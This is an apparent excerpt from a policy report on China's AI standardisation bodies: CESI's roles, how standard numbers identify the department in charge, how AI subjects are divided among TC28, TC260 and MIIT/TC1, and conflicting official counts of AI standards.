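CESI hosts the secretariats of both the AI subcommittee and the cybersecurity committee, which helps them coordinate. The AI subcommittee works on how agents connect, for example, while the cybersecurity committee has proposed security requirements for some agents. CESI staff can spot conflicting definitions early and tell each committee what the other is planning. The speed of the agent series also suggests that it helps to have one institute gather companies, organise pilots and lead the drafting.

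The disadvantage is that one institute under one ministry has a large say in what gets onto the agenda. MIIT is mainly concerned with industry, while other ministries may care more about patients, consumers or scientific research. Those ministries can still work through their own committees, and SAC can refuse a project. Companies can also pursue sector standards through an AI committee whose secretariat is at a different institute, but that committee also belongs to MIIT.

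CESI's roles are hardest to reconcile in large-model evaluation. It developed a benchmark called LMBench and used it to evaluate models for ten organisations, including Alibaba and Baidu. The evaluation produced a "whitelist" of general models. CESI also promotes LMBench to state-owned enterprises as a key reference for choosing a model. It therefore helps set the priorities for evaluation standards, runs the secretariat of the subcommittee that writes them, and tests products in the same field. There is no evidence that it has misused this position, but a company that objected to LMBench would have good reason to want someone other than CESI to consider its objection.

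The concentration seems more worrying when priorities are set than when standards are drafted. Working groups argue over drafts in front of outside observers, and SAC has to approve the result. The choice of priorities is much harder to check, because CESI reported collecting 187 needs but did not explain which ones were left out or who decided.

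## How to tell which body decides on an AI standard

The number of a Chinese AI standard shows its type and, while the standard is still a project, which government department is in charge. It doesn't show which committee is writing the standard. SAC's planning notices list the committee, and the foreword of the published text normally does too.

### From the number to the committee

Project 20263116-Q-252 will set basic security requirements for AI agents. It is the first of 29 mandatory standards planned in SAC's notice of 27 June 2026. In the project number, 2026 is the year, 3116 is the serial number, and Q marks a mandatory standard. The final 252 is the code of the department in charge, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission.

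In the notice, the Cyberspace office delegates the work to the national cybersecurity committee (TC260), which has 18 months to finish it. The drafters are China Mobile, CESI and the national computer emergency response centre, but CESI has no power to approve the text. A company that objects to the draft should therefore go to TC260 first, and then to the Cyberspace office. The notice does not mention the General Group.

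Other endings work the same way:

| Ending | Type | Department in charge | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| -Q-252 | National, mandatory | Cyberspace office | Security of AI agents |
| -T-469 | National, recommended | SAC | Maturity of companies' use of AI |
| -Z-469 | National, guidance | SAC | Grading of AI earphones |
| -Z-339 | National, guidance | MIIT | Grading of AI glasses |
| T-SJ | Sector, electronics | MIIT | Data collection for embodied AI |
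| T-YD | Sector, communications | MIIT | Benchmark tests for embodied AI |

The department can vary within a series. Of the nine planned parts on grading AI devices, seven have SAC's code, while the parts on televisions and glasses have MIIT's. SAMR's notice of 30 April 2026 approved those seven but not the other two. This may be a coincidence, but readers looking for the other two may need to check with MIIT as well as SAC.

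The letters in a sector standard's number identify its industry, which may not be obvious from the standard's subject. For example, *54项通信行业标准编号、名称及主要内容等一览表* (2026) lists YD/T 7075-2026, a communications standard for robots that perform remote surgery on blood vessels.

Headlines are a less reliable guide than numbers to which body decided on a standard. The title of Digital Policy Alert's *National Technical Committee on Information Technology Standardisation released Intelligence grading* credits TC28 with releasing the first part on AI devices, although SAMR and SAC approved it. Committees do issue some documents themselves. In May 2026, TC260 released guidelines on the ethics and safety of AI applications, which are not a national standard. *Guideline calls for human-centric AI* (Jiang and Shi, 2026) describes them as a reference document.

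### CESI's division of subjects

In its July 2025 work report, CESI divides AI standards among several committees:

| Body | Main AI subjects |
|---|---|
| TC28, information technology | Basic software, fit between software and chips, computing clusters, industry models, trustworthiness and management |
| TC260, cybersecurity | Security of generative AI, identification of AI-generated content |
| TC609, data | Classification and evaluation of high-quality datasets, formats for training data |
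| TC599, integrated circuits | Performance and evaluation of chips |
| MIIT/TC1 | Machine learning, computer vision, speech, large models, embodied AI and agents, all shared with TC28 |

TC28 does most of its AI work through the national AI subcommittee, which SAC approved on 18 March 2020. The subcommittee has a broad remit that includes trustworthiness.

The division is clearest for chips and least clear for data. TC609 evaluates datasets, but CESI also lists a project on trustworthy datasets and one on data for steel-industry models, both of which fit the subcommittee's programme. A published cybersecurity standard (GB/T 45652-2025) covers the data used to train and fine-tune generative models, and MIIT/TC1's remit also includes datasets. A reader therefore has to look up the particular standard to find out who decides what counts as good training data.

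SAC can formally share a subject between national committees by naming a lead and a deputy. *国家标准委关于下达2026年第一批推荐性国家标准采信团体标准计划的通知* (2026) lists the two roles in separate columns. For a standard on SparkLink, a Chinese short-range wireless system, SAC made TC28 the lead and TC260 the deputy. SparkLink is not an AI system, but SAC could use the same arrangement for AI standards.

### MIIT/TC1 and the national AI subcommittee

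MIIT/TC1 writes and revises sector standards for AI under the ministry's supervision, according to Xinhua's *China establishes technical committee to further AI standardization* (2024). It was the first technical committee that MIIT had set up. MIIT's founding plan gives it five areas of work:

- common foundations, such as terms, testing and reference architectures
- datasets, hardware and software platforms
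- general and industry-specific large models
- guides to using large models, and measures of how mature that use is
- safety governance, including risk, ethics, and data and information security.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) hosts MIIT/TC1's secretariat and must fund it. By the end of 2025, MIIT/TC1 had more than 800 member organisations and eight working groups, according to SESEC's *MIIT/TC01 AI Convened Second Plenary Meeting of 2025*. The working groups had passed 88 standards at review, and 52 were waiting for the ministry's approval.

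Almost all of these subjects overlap with those of the national AI subcommittee, whose secretariat is at CESI. The formal difference is that the subcommittee prepares national standards, which SAC approves, while MIIT/TC1 prepares sector standards, which MIIT approves.

In practice, the subcommittee also works on some sector standards. In December 2025 its embodied AI working group presented a system for evaluating robots, built on five planned standards. SESEC reported that one of these was 2024-1326T-SJ, an electronics-sector standard on data collection. A few days later MIIT/TC1 announced that its own standard on benchmark tests for embodied AI, 2024-1328T-YD, was nearly ready. The two numbers are very close, so MIIT probably planned both projects at about the same time. CAICT had already based a first round of tests on the benchmark standard, which six companies completed.

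No public record shows the General Group settling a dispute between the two committees. It may not have the authority, because CESI describes its job as harmonising the technical content of AI-related *national* standards. But SESEC credits the General Group and the subcommittee with jointly identifying 197 sector standards, so the group does at least help plan sector standards.

SESEC expects more interaction between the two committees, and possibly competition. MIIT seems better placed than the General Group to manage this, since it oversees MIIT/TC1 and supervises CESI. MIIT officials also follow both committees closely. Du Guangda, a deputy head of the ministry's science and technology department, spoke at the subcommittee's assembly in December 2025, and the ministry's chief engineer, Xie Shaofeng, spoke at MIIT/TC1's plenary the following week.

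SESEC's *CCSA/TC602 and MIIT/TC1 Deepen Collaboration for AI Standards and its Applications* describes a "clear division of responsibilities" between MIIT/TC1 and the AI committee of the China Communications Standards Association, as well as coordinated early reviews of standards. The association's chairman, who gave this account in July 2025, is also an adviser to MIIT/TC1. SESEC does not mention the General Group in connection with the arrangement.

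### The alignment standard, and what goes to TC260

In July 2025, two of the subcommittee's working groups, Model and Algorithm and Trustworthy AI, listed the same project on evaluating the alignment of large language models (number 20252039-Z-469). Alignment usually means how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend and value, but the draft's definition does not appear to be public. SESEC leaves out a digit of the project number in one of the two lists, so a search for that version will probably fail.

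The project's number shows that it is a national guidance document under SAC, but not which working group leads the drafting. The subject fits both groups because alignment involves both model testing and safety. CESI lists the project among its standards for evaluating general-purpose models, not its safety and governance standards. But its model evaluation diagram puts "value alignment" under security, next to legal compliance and privacy.

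The project's current status is unknown, so it is safest to describe it as a planned document whose publication is unconfirmed. By December 2025 the Model and Algorithm group's list no longer included it, but this is weak evidence of cancellation. Four other projects had also disappeared from the list, including the guide to selecting large models, which CESI had described as approved. The project may have continued under the Trustworthy AI group, for which SESEC did not give a full list that month. It is not among the 16 guidance documents that SAMR and SAC approved in April 2026, and no notice of its publication or cancellation appears to be public.

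Most of the safety standards on CESI's list belong to TC260. The list has 21 national standards and projects, and 14 of their titles begin with "Cybersecurity Technology", which is a good sign that TC260 is responsible. They cover:

- security requirements for generative AI services
- data labelling and training data
- guardrails, meaning controls on what a model takes in or produces
- detection of AI-generated content
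- security of agents, robots and models that run on devices
- protection of minors.

The best known is GB/T 45654-2025, on generative AI services, which took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET's translators doubt that the authorities can enforce the stricter measures in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

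The other seven titles on the list fit the subcommittee's remit. They include general rules on trustworthiness, guidelines on managing the risks of generative AI, and a management system for ethics review committees. One of the seven, on assessing how well an organisation manages AI risk, became GB/T 46347-2025 that October.

TC260 generally deals with attacks, harmful content and data security, while the subcommittee deals with whether a system is trustworthy and whether its owner manages risk well. Some subjects, such as agents, fall under both.

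### The three totals of July 2025

SESEC's accounts of the July 2025 meetings give three different totals for published standards:

| Total | How SESEC describes it | What it probably counts |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Published national AI standards, from the General Group's report | Published national standards |
| 43 | Published standards, from the working groups' reports | National, association and international standards, perhaps with some counted twice |
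| 83 | Published national standards, from the subcommittee's overview | National standards at every stage, including planned ones |

SESEC's count of 27 published national standards is the most reliable, because SESEC counts the 20 standards in development and the 3 in early research separately.

The figure of 43 covers a different set, because working groups report every standard they have worked on, whoever issued it. The group on chips and systems, for example, listed five national standards, four association standards and one international one. Some standards may also be counted twice, at least among the 87 in development, because the alignment project and a project on combining different AI chips each appear in two groups' lists. Some groups' standards may be missing, since SESEC writes that "all 17" working groups reported, but its other report counts 27 groups.

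SESEC probably misdescribed the figure of 83. In December it wrote that the subcommittee and the General Group had *identified* 83 national standards and 197 sector standards by July. The sector figure is the sum of the 25 published standards, 127 in development and 45 in early research listed in the General Group's report, so it covers standards at every stage, and the 83 presumably does too.

The national figures don't match as closely. The General Group's 27, 20 and 3 total 50, which leaves 33 unexplained. Guidance documents could account for the difference, since CESI's report includes more than 20 guidance projects that SESEC's summary may have left out, but this is a guess. The subcommittee's overview also gives 53 published sector standards, while the General Group's report gives 25, and that difference is unexplained too.

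By December 2025 the number of identified standards had grown to 344, with 136 national and 208 sector standards. This total includes unfinished standards.

### The official figures of 2026

MIIT gave the broadest total of 2026 on 26 August, when vice minister Xin Guobin told a press conference that China had developed nearly 200 key AI standards, according to Xinhua's *我国已成功研制近200项人工智能关键标准* (2026). Xinhua does not report how many were national standards or how many were already in force, so the figure can't be compared directly with the 2025 totals.

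In its latest figures, announced on 24 November, SAMR said China had led the development of 78 international AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). Of these, 29 cover common foundations and 49 cover applications such as smart cities and manufacturing. The total is much higher than the 11 projects SESEC counted in December 2025, mainly because SESEC looked only at the international AI subcommittee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42.

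No official total of published *national* AI standards for 2026 appears to be public. In July SAMR and SAC approved a batch of 508 national standards, including some on AI, but a Securities Times report on the batch gives no separate figure for AI. The July 2025 total of 27 is certainly out of date, because SAMR and SAC have since published at least the standard on AI risk management, seven guidance documents on AI devices and the series on connecting agents.

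The two agencies also presented their work differently. Xin mentioned the standards while describing how far AI had spread through Chinese industry, from product design to maintenance. He added that MIIT was organising trials of AI ethics review in several cities. SAMR emphasised China's influence abroad. It presented the 78 standards as a contribution to other countries and highlighted a China-led proposal on the risks of generative AI.

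Xinhua's reports of the two press conferences do not mention the General Group. The omission means little in the MIIT report, which is only a paragraph long. It is more telling in the SAMR report, because SAMR's officials talked about coordination. According to Wang (2026), *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准*, Sun Wei of SAMR said the agency had worked with MIIT and other ministries and had itself coordinated 15 technical bodies on the application standards.
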